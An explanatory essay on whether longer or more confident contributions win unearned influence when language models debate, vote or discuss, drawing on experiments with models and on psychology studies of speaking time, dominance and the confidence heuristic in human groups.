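# Length and confidence as sources of influence when language models deliberate

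## How language models deliberate and how to tell an unearned advantage

Deliberation among language models is any procedure that reaches one decision by exchanging or comparing several model outputs. A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to produce more text, and it can give different answers to the same question. Developers therefore have several copies of a model, or several different models, debate a question, vote on it or talk until they agree. They use these procedures to answer hard questions and to grade other models' answers. Some safety researchers also hope to use them to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

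Under any procedure, a contribution may determine the decision because it is right, or because it is longer or sounds more confident than the others. Researchers disagree about how often length or confidence has this effect and how much damage it does, partly because their experiments measure different things under the same name.

An easy question will do for illustration: what is the capital of Australia? Canberra is right, and Sydney is the tempting mistake.

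### Four ways to reach a decision

**Debate before a judge.** Two agents (an agent is one running copy of a model with its own task) argue, and a judge reads the arguments and picks a winner without arguing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each states an answer, here Canberra and Sydney. The rules also allow both to give the same answer.
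3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge, a human in the original proposal, reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. In many later experiments, researchers assign each agent an answer to defend instead of letting it choose. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for instance, each debater had to argue for a different answer, and the judge gave a probability instead of just picking an answer.

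Debaters' statements can differ in length. The advocate of Sydney can write three paragraphs about the harbour and the opera house, while the advocate of Canberra writes one line about where Parliament sits. Irving and colleagues saw little merit in length. They argued that most long arguments are long because they cover many branches, and a debate needs only one branch that the opponent cannot refute. Debaters can also express confidence, either through wording ("there is no doubt that...") or through a number attached to a claim.

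In a **jury**, several judges read the same material, reach separate verdicts and combine them, usually by vote. The case for juries goes back to 1785, when Condorcet showed that a majority is more likely to be right as the jury grows, provided that each judge is right more often than not and the judges err independently. For example, if three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time.

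Independence is the weak point. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority label of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a standard formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

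Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. Errors can be even more correlated among copies of a single model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 among copies of Alibaba's Qwen3 on one benchmark. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends using three or four models from different families to reduce this correlation, but notes that a misconception they all share still produces a unanimous and confident error.

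Jurors who vote separately cannot sway one another, so length and tone influence them only through the texts they read. If most jurors prefer longer texts, though, the verdict will reflect that preference. Confidence can also affect the verdict through the voting rule, if the rule gives more weight to jurors who are more confident.

In **peer discussion**, no agent acts as judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that most later work follows. Each agent first answers alone. The program then adds the other agents' answers to each agent's instructions and asks for an updated response, and it can repeat this for several rounds. An agent that changes its answer from Sydney to Canberra after reading the others' answers has made a flip.

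Du and colleagues had three agents, running on the ChatGPT of the time, debate arithmetic problems for two rounds. This raised accuracy from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, while a vote among agents that never read one another's answers reached only 69.0%. In their example, a problem about a treasure chest, one agent reached 225 gems through lengthy trial and error, and the other reached the correct answer of 595 with a short calculation. After two rounds of reading each other's answers, both said 595. The longer answer did not prevail, though this is one example chosen to show the method. Du and colleagues also found the agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

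Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formalized the procedure in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. In round 0, each agent answers the question. In every later round, it receives the question and every agent's previous response, including its own, and writes a new response. After the last round, a majority vote decides the final answer. Using small models from 2024 and earlier, they found that discussion made all ten groups they tested less accurate on common-sense questions than a vote on the initial answers.

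A long response takes up more of what every other agent reads, so it can have more influence, although details of the set-up can limit this. Wynn and colleagues, for example, asked for bullet-point reasoning and had a model summarise any responses too large to fit. A confident agent, such as one sure that the answer is Sydney, may persuade the others and may also refuse to change its own answer.

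The rule for ending a discussion also matters. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares discussions that end in a vote with discussions that end once more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agree. Agents took 1.42 rounds on average to reach agreement and 3.38 to decide by vote, partly because voting could not start until the third round was over. Under an agreement rule, a contribution that enough agents quickly accept can end the discussion before anyone re-examines it.

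A deciding agent reads its peers' opinions and gives the final answer. Unlike a judge, it has to produce its own answer and may reject everything it has read. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent the question and the opinions of five peers, in random order so that no place in the order had a consistent advantage. Suppose four peers write one sentence each for Canberra and a fifth writes three paragraphs for Sydney. Most of the text then supports Sydney, even though four of the five peers chose Canberra.

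### Length, tone and confidence

These cues often occur together, and experiments often change more than one at once. Length is the number of words. Assertive tone is wording that leaves out doubt, however certain the speaker is. Confidence can be stated or internal. Stated confidence is the certainty an agent expresses in words or as a number, such as "I am 90% sure it is Canberra". Internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to its possible answers. Researchers can measure it directly if they have access to the model's workings, or estimate it by asking the same question many times and checking how well the answers agree.

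A language model's stated confidence is a poor match for its internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to rate their certainty from 0 to 10 on eight sets of classification questions, and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models assigned. Across questions, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Adding criticism or approval to the prompt could raise the ratings without making them match the probabilities any better.

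Wording is also a poor guide to a model's confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied 13 models. For each hedging phrase a model used, such as "I think" or "it is likely that", they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it. The averages for different phrases were close together and varied by subject. The models kept the phrases in roughly the same order across tasks, but much of that order came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the unhedged sentences were excluded, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader may therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but very little from whether it writes "probably" or "I think".

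Whether confidence deserves influence depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated agent gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Zhang and colleagues found an error of 0.287 for models with extra training to follow instructions, compared with 0.191 for the models before that training. An older study, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), reports that about 15% of strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, were wrong on a broad multiple-choice exam.

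An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a group tell its good answers from its bad ones. Agents can also differ in how much they overstate their confidence. Suppose one agent always reports 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always reports 75% and is right 75% of the time. A group that follows the more confident agent will always follow the less accurate one.

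### Padding and added reasons

Length bias is a preference for the longer of two texts beyond what its extra content deserves. A writer could lengthen an argument that Canberra is Australia's capital by repeating the claim in three ways, or by adding that Parliament has met there since 1927. Only the fact about Parliament is a reason, so a judge is right to give it weight. An experiment on length bias therefore has to add words without adding reasons.

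Researchers usually have another model rewrite the texts. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) instructs the model to make a text about 50% longer by using redundant phrasing and restating points, without adding new facts, arguments or conclusions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) shortened texts and changed their tone in separate edits. One edit compressed texts to about 69% of their length while preserving every technical claim and number. The other removed hedges and rhetorical emphasis while holding length almost constant, because deleting hedges would otherwise make a text shorter as well as bolder.

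A useful check for length bias includes cases where the longer text is better. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, paired answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that should have tied with them, and paired complete answers with cut-off ones. A judge that prefers the longer text in both sets has a length bias, whereas one that prefers it only over the cut-off answers is responding to content.

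It is hard to pad a text without changing anything else about it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested language models for hidden biases in tasks that included judging job applicants. A quality check by a language model rejected résumé length as a factor because the edits changed more than length. The researchers then examined 40 pairs of edits by hand and found that the rewriting model could not change length without also changing what the résumé told the reader. Rewriting also affects style. *RATE* (2024), a study of reward models (programs that score text during training), addresses this by rewriting twice. It shortens a long text, lengthens it again, and compares the two rewritten versions, so that both carry the rewriter's habits. Its estimates of the effect of length differed noticeably from those based on a single rewrite.

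### Giving the cue to both sides

A fair test has to hold content fixed and vary which side gets the cue. To show that length increases influence independently of correctness, an experiment has to lengthen the correct side's argument in some trials and the incorrect side's in others.

Many experiments pad only one side's argument. Ko and colleagues lengthened only arguments for wrong answers, and *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* padded only the worse response. This design is reasonable for measuring how much damage an attacker could do, but it leaves two possible explanations for a fall in accuracy. The judge may favor long texts, or long texts may make its verdicts less accurate whichever side they support. If padding the Canberra argument lowers accuracy just as much as padding the Sydney argument does, length has made the verdict noisier without giving either side an advantage.

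A two-sided design can tell these apart. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used one for debates over detective stories, although their "verbosity" condition adds a second supporting reason and so goes beyond padding. The natural measure is the shift toward the longer (or surer) side:

shift = ½ × (win rate when a side has the cue − win rate when its opponent has it)

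In a hypothetical example, the correct side wins 70% of debates when both sides' arguments are the same length, 78% when its own are longer, and 62% when its opponent's are longer. The shift due to length is 8 percentage points, half the difference between 78% and 62%. The incorrect side's win rates give the same shift, since it wins 38% when its arguments are longer and 22% when they are shorter.

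### Influence and harm

A shift of 8 points sounds like a loss of accuracy, and it need not be one. What happens to accuracy depends on which side tends to be longer:

| Share of cases in which the right side is longer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 70.0% |
| 20% | 65.2% |

In the bottom row, the wrong side is longer in 80% of cases, so accuracy is 0.2 × 78 + 0.8 × 62 = 65.2%. The shift is the same in every row. When each side is longer half the time, length still changes who wins particular debates, but it causes as many errors as it prevents, so overall accuracy stays at 70%.

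These figures are symmetrical for convenience, and real ones may not be. Suppose the right side wins 72% of the time when it is longer and 56% when its opponent is longer. The shift is still 8 points, but if each side is longer equally often, accuracy averages 64%, compared with 70% at equal length. Experiments therefore need to include equal-length trials as well as measure the shift. Judging the harm in actual use also requires knowing how often wrong answers are longer or more confident than right ones, which an experiment that assigns length or confidence can't measure.

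### Three views of what wins

One view is that longer and more confident contributions gain unearned influence, because judges and other agents mistake length and confidence for quality. A second view is that length and confidence are useful signs of who is right, because an agent that knows the answer tends to have more to say for it and more reason to be sure. A third view is that majorities, speaking order and prior beliefs decide most outcomes, and that the length and confidence of any single contribution matter far less.

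The claim that length and confidence have unearned influence holds only if answers shift clearly when the extra words are just padding or the extra certainty is just tone. The favorable view, which mainly concerns the table's left-hand column, holds only if the correct side is the longer or more confident one well over half the time. Both could be true. Those who stress majorities and prior beliefs can accept a shift if it is small compared with the effect of adding one more agent to a side. They can also cite *Debate or Vote* (2025), which found that a group's expected accuracy was about the same after a round of discussion as before. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on medical questions was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds, though on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

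## The view that talking more and sounding sure win influence without merit

Researchers who expect length and confidence to win unearned influence among language models base much of their case on studies of people. They argue that listeners in a meeting give credit to whoever talks most and sounds surest, and check only loosely whether that person is right. An extreme version of this view, the babble hypothesis, holds that how much people speak determines whether others see them as leaders, regardless of the quality of what they say.

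### Speaking time and leadership

Some earlier tests of the babble hypothesis changed how much people spoke, but restricted what participants could say to one another or find out. Studies of freer conversation often ignored traits that might make someone both talkative and a natural leader. MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid both problems in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*. They recorded 256 students in 33 groups of four to ten as each group played a military or business simulation on a computer. Each group had 10 minutes to plan and 60 minutes to play. The researchers randomly chose one member of each group as the operator, who worked the controls. After the planning, and again after the game, each participant named one to five people who had emerged as leaders.

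Students who spoke for longer received more votes, in line with the large positive correlation found in earlier studies. The relationship held after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality, gender, knowledge of the game and the operator's role. They also used a two-stage statistical method, because a trait or a role might produce both the talking and the votes. Men received about one extra vote on average. MacLaren told Dolan (2021), who covered the study for the psychology news site PsyPost, that no observable sign of better participation seemed to account for the extra vote. At least some of the votes therefore depended on something other than merit.

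These controls have limits. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, points out that a group can make one member talk more by asking them questions or waiting for their reply, in which case speaking time partly reflects status the group has already granted. A larger gap is that the controls describe the speaker and not the speech. A student who spends ten minutes explaining the rules and dividing up the work has arguably earned the votes, and adjusting for intelligence does not remove the value of what that student said. The experiment did not vary the amount of talk while holding its content fixed, so it cannot separate verbosity from useful talk. MacLaren acknowledged much of this to Dolan, saying that speaking time may stand in for other behavior, such as interruptions, posture or changes in pitch, or for content that researchers have not yet found a good way to measure.

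The basic result has also appeared with a different task. In *Signaling with babble?* (2025), Andrew Loignon and colleagues studied 38 teams, with more than 190 members in total, during a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Members who spoke for longer on average again looked more like leaders to their teammates. Variability in speaking time did not show the same relationship.

A broader body of work looks at dominance instead of leadership. Schmid Mast (2002), in *Dominance as expressed and inferred through speaking time*, combined the results of many studies and found a significant link between dominance and speaking time. The link was stronger among men than among women, stronger in single-gender groups than in mixed ones, and grew steadily with group size. It was also stronger in studies of whether observers take talkative people to be dominant than in studies of whether dominant people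 talk more. Hall, Coats and LeBeau, in *Nonverbal Behavior and the Vertical Dimension of Social Relations*, found a similar pattern for a wide range of behavior, including gaze, touch and use of the voice. People believed that far more behaviors go with power and status than actually do, and believed the relationships to be stronger than they are.

### Certainty and perceived competence

Votes for a leader do not show that listeners mistake talk for ability, but *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (2009) comes closer. In two studies, Anderson and Kilduff videotaped small groups at work and measured dominance as a personality trait, the tendency to behave assertively and forcefully. Teammates, outside observers and research staff all rated dominant members as more competent, even after controlling for actual ability. The outside observers' ratings are telling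 because these observers had no reason to flatter anyone and no place in the group to protect. They were also closer than teammates to the position of a judge in a debate.

In the second study, according to the psychology site PsyBlog, the groups worked on maths problems in competition with another group. Mathematical ability is fairly easy to measure, so the task was well suited to checking for a gap between competence and reputation. In remarks reproduced in *survival of the loudest*, on the business site Management-Issues, Anderson said that members in the top quarter for dominance gave answers 63% of the time, compared with 36% for members in the bottom quarter, although the two sets of people were equally competent. On 94% of the problems, the first answer offered became the group's final answer.

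Whether the 94% figure shows harm depends on how good the first answers were. If the member who had solved the problem usually spoke first, a group would do well to accept that answer and move on. Showing harm would require knowing how often a group kept a wrong first answer while another member had the right one. The figure also concerns speaking order rather than dominance itself, so dominant members benefit only to the extent that they speak first.

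Dominance can do harm even when group members are equally competent. A group that always follows its most dominant member does no worse than one that follows a member picked at random, but it misses the accuracy it could gain from a vote among members who err independently. Real groups show some sign of this loss. MacLaren pointed Dolan to work by Anita Woolley's collective intelligence research group that links very uneven speaking time to poorer group performance. That link is a correlation, and it may arise because struggling groups leave the talking to one person.

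Unfounded certainty can also win lasting status. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, reported six studies of people who overrate themselves. In one, 242 MBA students marked the entries they recognized in a list of historical names, events and literary works, some of which, such as "Queen Shaddock", the researchers had invented. At the end of the semester, the students who had claimed to recognize the most invented entries had the highest status in their project teams, although their teammates had had months to notice the overconfidence.

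Another of the six studies found that overconfident people talked more, used a more confident tone, offered more information and answers, and seemed more relaxed, and that observers took this behavior for competence. Length and assertive tone occurred together, as they often do in writing by language models, so the result doesn't show how much effect either would have had alone. The last two studies found that wanting status makes people more overconfident.

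This supports the claim that certainty wins standing without merit more strongly than the work on speaking time does, because the researchers knew that some of the students' claims had no basis. The students won status, but nobody recorded whether their teams adopted more wrong answers because of them.

### Judging competence by what is easy to see

The usual explanation for these results is substitution. Listeners want to know who is competent, but they cannot see competence directly, and in a ten-minute planning session they have little chance to test anyone's claims. They can easily see who is talking and who sounds certain. People who know a subject often do speak about it more readily and with less hesitation, so listeners come to associate fluent, confident talk with knowledge. They then go on using that association when the speaker is merely talkative or bold. (Psychologists who study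 the "confidence heuristic" regard the same habit as a reasonable rule of thumb.)

A cue's validity is its correlation with actual competence, and its use is its correlation with the competence that listeners perceive. The obvious test for unearned influence is whether use exceeds validity. It seems to in the comparisons that Schmid Mast and Hall and colleagues made for dominance and status.

Speaking time can correlate more strongly with perceived competence than with actual competence even when listeners make no mistake. Suppose a listener knows only how long each member of a group spoke, and speaking time has a correlation of 0.2 with competence. The listener's best policy is to rank everyone by speaking time. Perceived competence will then have a correlation of 1.0 with speaking time, five times the cue's validity. The listener would be mistaken to give someone who talks one standard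 deviation more than average credit for more than 0.2 standard deviations of extra competence, or to keep relying on speaking time once better information was available.

This objection applies at most partly to the maths groups. Dominance had roughly no validity as a sign of ability in those groups, since the most and least dominant members were equally able, so giving dominant people credit for ability could not have made the ratings more accurate. The objection is similarly limited for the invented entries in the MBA study, because claiming to recognize a queen who never existed is not a sign of historical knowledge.

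If substitution is the right explanation, the cues should matter less when listeners can check a claim themselves. A long speech arguing that Sydney is the capital of Australia should count for little once someone points out that Parliament sits in Canberra. The best opening move in a military simulation is much harder to check. The same reasoning suggests that talk should matter less when people already know one another's standing. MacLaren told Dolan that the few studies of groups with a known hierarchy, such as formal positions in an organization, have given less consistent results than laboratory studies of strangers. This fits the explanation, but MacLaren said the reason for the discrepancy is still unclear.

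### From people to language models

Ko and colleagues cite Schmid Mast and MacLaren and colleagues to support their expectation of a "dominant speaker effect" among models, and say that people often mistake verbosity for competence. However, MacLaren and colleagues counted votes for leaders, not ratings of competence. The analogy also holds only if language models could somehow acquire a habit that people show in meetings.

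Language models might learn from their training text to agree with long or emphatic contributions. That text includes interviews, online discussions and records of meetings. If such contributions tend to win agreement there, a model that learns to continue the conversation may also learn to write the agreeing reply. It is unclear how often these contributions win agreement, though, because an emphatic online post can just as easily start an argument.

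Developers also tune models on human preferences, usually by having people compare two responses to the same request and training the model to produce responses like the ones they preferred. A rater who cannot check a medical answer may choose the longer, more confident one, for the same reason that a listener in a meeting might defer to a fluent colleague. Over many comparisons, the model would learn to give longer, more confident answers. Zhang and colleagues found larger calibration errors in models with extra training to follow instructions, which is consistent with this account, though other parts of that training could be responsible.

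Both routes explain why a model might write long, assertive answers better than they explain why it would defer to such answers from others. They apply most readily to deference in model judges and reward models, because developers can train these directly on people's verdicts, including verdicts that rest on length or tone. They apply less readily to an agent in a peer discussion, which has usually worked out its own answer. A preference for writing at length need not make that agent abandon its answer when another agent writes more.

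Peer discussion among language models also lacks several features of human groups. People in a meeting share limited time, so a member who talks for five minutes takes those minutes from everyone else. In a peer discussion, every agent writes its own response, so three paragraphs in favor of Sydney do not shorten the case for Canberra unless the program has to cut or summarize the text. The dominant students in the maths groups answered more often than others, and the first answer nearly always stood. In the standard form of peer discussion, every agent answers every question before reading anyone else's answer, which removes both advantages. They could return in a system where agents speak in turn.

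Status is also mostly absent when language models deliberate. The MBA students built reputations over a semester, whereas a deciding agent may read five unnamed opinions about a single question and never encounter their authors again. Agents have no evident desire for status that would push them toward overconfidence, but training could have the same effect. If developers reward a debater for winning, and assertive wording wins, training will favor assertive wording.

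A written argument also has no pitch, posture or visible gender. MacLaren allows that some of these might account for much of the effect of speaking time. If they do, lengthening a text would have much less effect than making a person talk longer.

Having standing in a group is also different from having one's answers adopted. A group may pick a talkative member to coordinate its work and still reject that member's answer to a particular question. The human findings imply worse decisions by models only if talking more brings standing, standing gets answers adopted, and the adopted answers are wrong more often than those they displace. MacLaren and colleagues measured the first of these links. The maths groups' attachment to first answers is evidence about which answers groups adopt, but it doesn't show whether those answers prevailed because of dominance or because they came early.

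Substitution could still carry over to language models, because it needs only a reader who cannot easily check a claim and a cue visible in the text. Assertive wording and unfounded claims to expertise are both visible cues, and there is fairly good evidence that people reward unwarranted certainty. Length is visible too, but the evidence from people is weaker because the studies of speaking time did not separate extra words from extra content. For both cues, the analogy predicts little effect on questions the reading model can answer itself and a larger effect on questions beyond its ability, which is where safety researchers most want to use debate.

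## The view that length and confidence are useful signs of who is right

A listener who cannot check a claim may do best to believe the most confident speaker. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. Its defenders accept that people credit confident speakers with knowledge those speakers have not shown, but argue that the heuristic usually works because people tend to be confident when they know something.

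### Why confidence can be informative

As Pulford, Colman and colleagues recount in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), Thomas and McFadyen introduced the heuristic in 1995 as pure game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on several people's choices. In Thomas and McFadyen's model, two people want the same outcome, but one has better information and can't easily pass it on. They assumed that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners find confident messages more persuasive. They showed that a pair with these two habits reliably reaches the outcome that is best for both.

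Pulford and colleagues illustrate this with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either option. Ava speaks more firmly, Ben defers, and both eat better, even if Ava never gives her reason. The account does not cover a used-car dealer who promises that a car has five good years left, because the dealer gains from a sale whether or not the promise is true.

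Some simple probability shows why deferring can be right. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the outset, and two well-calibrated speakers with independent evidence disagree. One is 90% sure of Canberra and the other 60% sure of Sydney. If p and q are their confidence levels, then

odds for Canberra = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)] = 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 to 1

which makes Canberra about 86% likely. The odds favor the first speaker whenever p is larger than q, so a listener who knows nothing else should always side with the surer one.

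People behave as if confidence were informative. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to an early report on this research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two thirds of students preferred the overconfident adviser, although both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 fictional stocks.

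Critics of confidence can cite this result just as easily, since the students thought the bolder adviser knew more. A client who only wants to know whether a stock will rise or fall loses nothing by hiring the overconfident adviser, but a client deciding how much money to stake could lose a lot. The experiments can't show whether confidence normally indicates accuracy, because the researchers designed the advisers so that it didn't.

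Confidence is a useful sign of who is right only if it arises from real differences in evidence, and Pulford and colleagues designed their three experiments so that it would. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. On the critical trials, one member had a composite picture that closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other had a picture that resembled none of them. They could talk for two minutes but could not see each other's picture. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose differently. Members with the good picture were more confident (70 against 57 on a 100-point scale) and persuaded their partners on 61% of trials, compared with 32% for members with the poor picture.

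The researchers had also given the pictures to 32 people who worked alone. These people chose the right face 7% of the time with the poor picture and 73% of the time with the good one. In the pairs, members who had seen the poor picture were right 60% of the time, and those who had seen the good one 66%. Discussion made the better-informed members slightly less accurate and the worse-informed members much more accurate, so average accuracy was about 63% with discussion and 40% without it.

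The effect was larger in the second experiment, in which 82 people judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. Members with strong evidence prevailed on 86% of trials and members with weak evidence on 8%. The third experiment repeated the task with 78 students, some talking face to face and others typing messages from separate rooms. Members with strong evidence prevailed on 85% of trials, with no detectable difference between those who talked and those who typed. Informed people can evidently persuade others without being seen or heard, which makes the finding more relevant to language models than most research on meetings.

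Stated confidence may have contributed little to this, however. The students who typed rarely discussed how sure they were. Instead, the better-informed member usually proposed an answer first, and across the third experiment members with strong evidence did so on 73% of trials. This makes the maths groups' attachment to first answers seem more reasonable, since the person who answers first is often the one who knows. But going first was also associated with persuasion when the evidence was weak, and members with dominant personalities were more persuasive in that condition. Peer discussion among models usually lacks the cue of who answered first, because all the agents give their first answers independently.

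### What pairs gain by sharing confidence

Deferring to a better-informed partner can at best bring a pair up to that partner's level. Two people who each know something may do better than either alone. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested this with pairs who watched two brief displays and decided which one contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. Each member decided alone, and if they disagreed they talked until they reached a joint decision. The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how sharply a person's choices respond to a difference in contrast. If partners share only their confidence, and share it accurately, the best sensitivity a pair can reach is

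pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

where s₁ and s₂ are the members' own sensitivities. Two equally sensitive people together are 41% more sensitive than either alone. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the pair beats its better member by only 6%. If one is a quarter as sensitive, the pair does 12% worse than its better member would alone. The break-even point is a ratio of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Confidence reflects how strong a signal seems compared with a person's own visual noise, so a poor observer brings as much noise to the joint decision as a good one, and much less signal.

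The results fitted the formula. Fifteen pairs whose members had similar ability outperformed their better members. When the researchers secretly added noise to one member's display, the benefit disappeared, and most pairs with a ratio below 0.4 did worse than the better member. In two further experiments, pairs who could talk freely still gained when they never learned the right answer, while pairs who could exchange only their choices gained nothing, even though they learned the right answer after every trial.

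Partners of unequal ability can protect themselves to some extent if they know how far to trust each other's confidence. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) compared the joint decisions of 29 pairs with a mechanical rule that always takes the more confident member's answer. The rule did as well as the pairs when the members were nearly equal in ability and worse when they were not. The pairs gave more weight to the member whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. They had 256 trials with feedback to learn which member that was.

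### Questions that mislead most people

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012), people answered questions alone, without discussion, and rated their confidence. Koriat then matched people of similar accuracy into hypothetical pairs and took the more confident member's answer to each question. He first put the ratings on a common scale so that people who always gave high ratings had no advantage. On the contrast task, the chosen answers were more accurate than the better member's own answers in 18 of 19 pairs. Accuracy rose further, from 69.9% with pairs to 71.9% with groups of three, when he took the most confident member's answer.

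Koriat also used pairs of irregular lines and asked which line was longer. He included many pairs for which most people choose the wrong line, and there the rule backfired:

| Task | Better member | Surer answer | Less sure answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |

Koriat argues that confidence follows the popular answer, whether or not it is correct, because people answer a question by recalling a few clues from a stock they largely share with others, and feel sure when those clues agree. In his example, the more confident of two people is more likely to be right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

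Made-up numbers show how this happens. Suppose each person recalls three clues at random and picks the answer that most of them favor. A person is sure if all three agree and unsure if they split two to one. For Norway, 70% of the clues in the shared stock favor Oslo:

- All three clues favor Oslo 34.3% of the time, and two of the three do so 44.1% of the time, so one person alone is right 78.4% of the time.
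- A sure person is right 93% of the time and an unsure person 70%.
- Taking the surer of two people, and tossing a coin when they are equally sure, gives the right answer 83.7% of the time.

For Australia, 70% of the clues favor Sydney, the wrong answer, so by the same arithmetic surer people are less likely to be right. One person alone is right 21.6% of the time, but a sure person is right only 7% of the time. Of two people, the surer is right 16.3% of the time and the less sure 26.9%. This happens even though everyone honestly reports how well their clues agree.

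The value of the rule therefore depends on how many questions mislead most people. Across Koriat's two perceptual tasks, taking the surer answer gained 3.4 percentage points over the better member when most people were right and lost 6.7 when most were wrong. At those rates, the rule does better than that member overall if fewer than about a third of the questions are misleading. This threshold is little help with any particular question, because a group that could recognize a misleading one would already doubt its answer. Ralph Hertwig, commenting on the results in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, asked whether any cue could identify such questions in advance.

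Discussion can strengthen the effect of misleading clues instead of exposing them. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), pairs of people judged line lengths and answered true-or-false geography questions, first alone and then by negotiating a joint answer. Discussion improved accuracy on questions people tended to get right and reduced it on those they tended to get wrong. Both effects were larger than those of choosing the more confident partner's answer. On the questions people tended to get wrong, discussion also made them more confident in their mistakes.

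### When reasons compete with confidence

Neither of Koriat's tasks gave people much basis for argument. In a maths problem, someone with the right answer can prove it, so confidence should matter less, but the evidence is mixed. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, reports counts from a 1997 study in which Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs solve easy maths problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

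Confidence thus helped more often than it hurt, mainly because the surer member was right twice as often as wrong. The pairs were also somewhat selective, resisting the surer member in 5 of the 12 cases where that member was wrong and never when that member was right. These are small numbers, and Zarnoth and Sniezek found in their wider analysis that confidence had more influence than its link with accuracy explained. Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017) likewise found, in *When Confidence and Competence Collide*, that surer members swayed decisions in online team discussions even when they were no more competent than their teammates, and that teams often did worse as a result.

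Trouche and colleagues looked for problems on which good reasons would persuade people. They gave 42 students three trick questions. One asked the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though most people first think of 10. Each student then read another student's argument. The arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, and none contained words such as "obviously" or "I guess". Students who had answered wrongly and read a correct argument switched 45% of the time. No student with the right answer switched to a wrong one. In later experiments with group discussion, a member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident.

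These problems are a favorable case because the proof is short and readers can check it themselves. Still, they show that people can disregard confidence when they have better evidence.

### What overconfidence costs once people find out

Confidence remains a useful sign of who is right if confident speakers lose credibility when they make mistakes, because bluffing is then risky. In studies from 2007 and 2008, Tenney and colleagues asked people to assess hypothetical eyewitnesses. An error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but hurt a hesitant witness's much less. The researchers concluded that listeners assume a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy until they see evidence otherwise.

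*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested how confidence affects an adviser's credibility, with prizes for accuracy. Its 184 participants estimated people's weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a fuller picture. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and cautious ones 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each estimate. Confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

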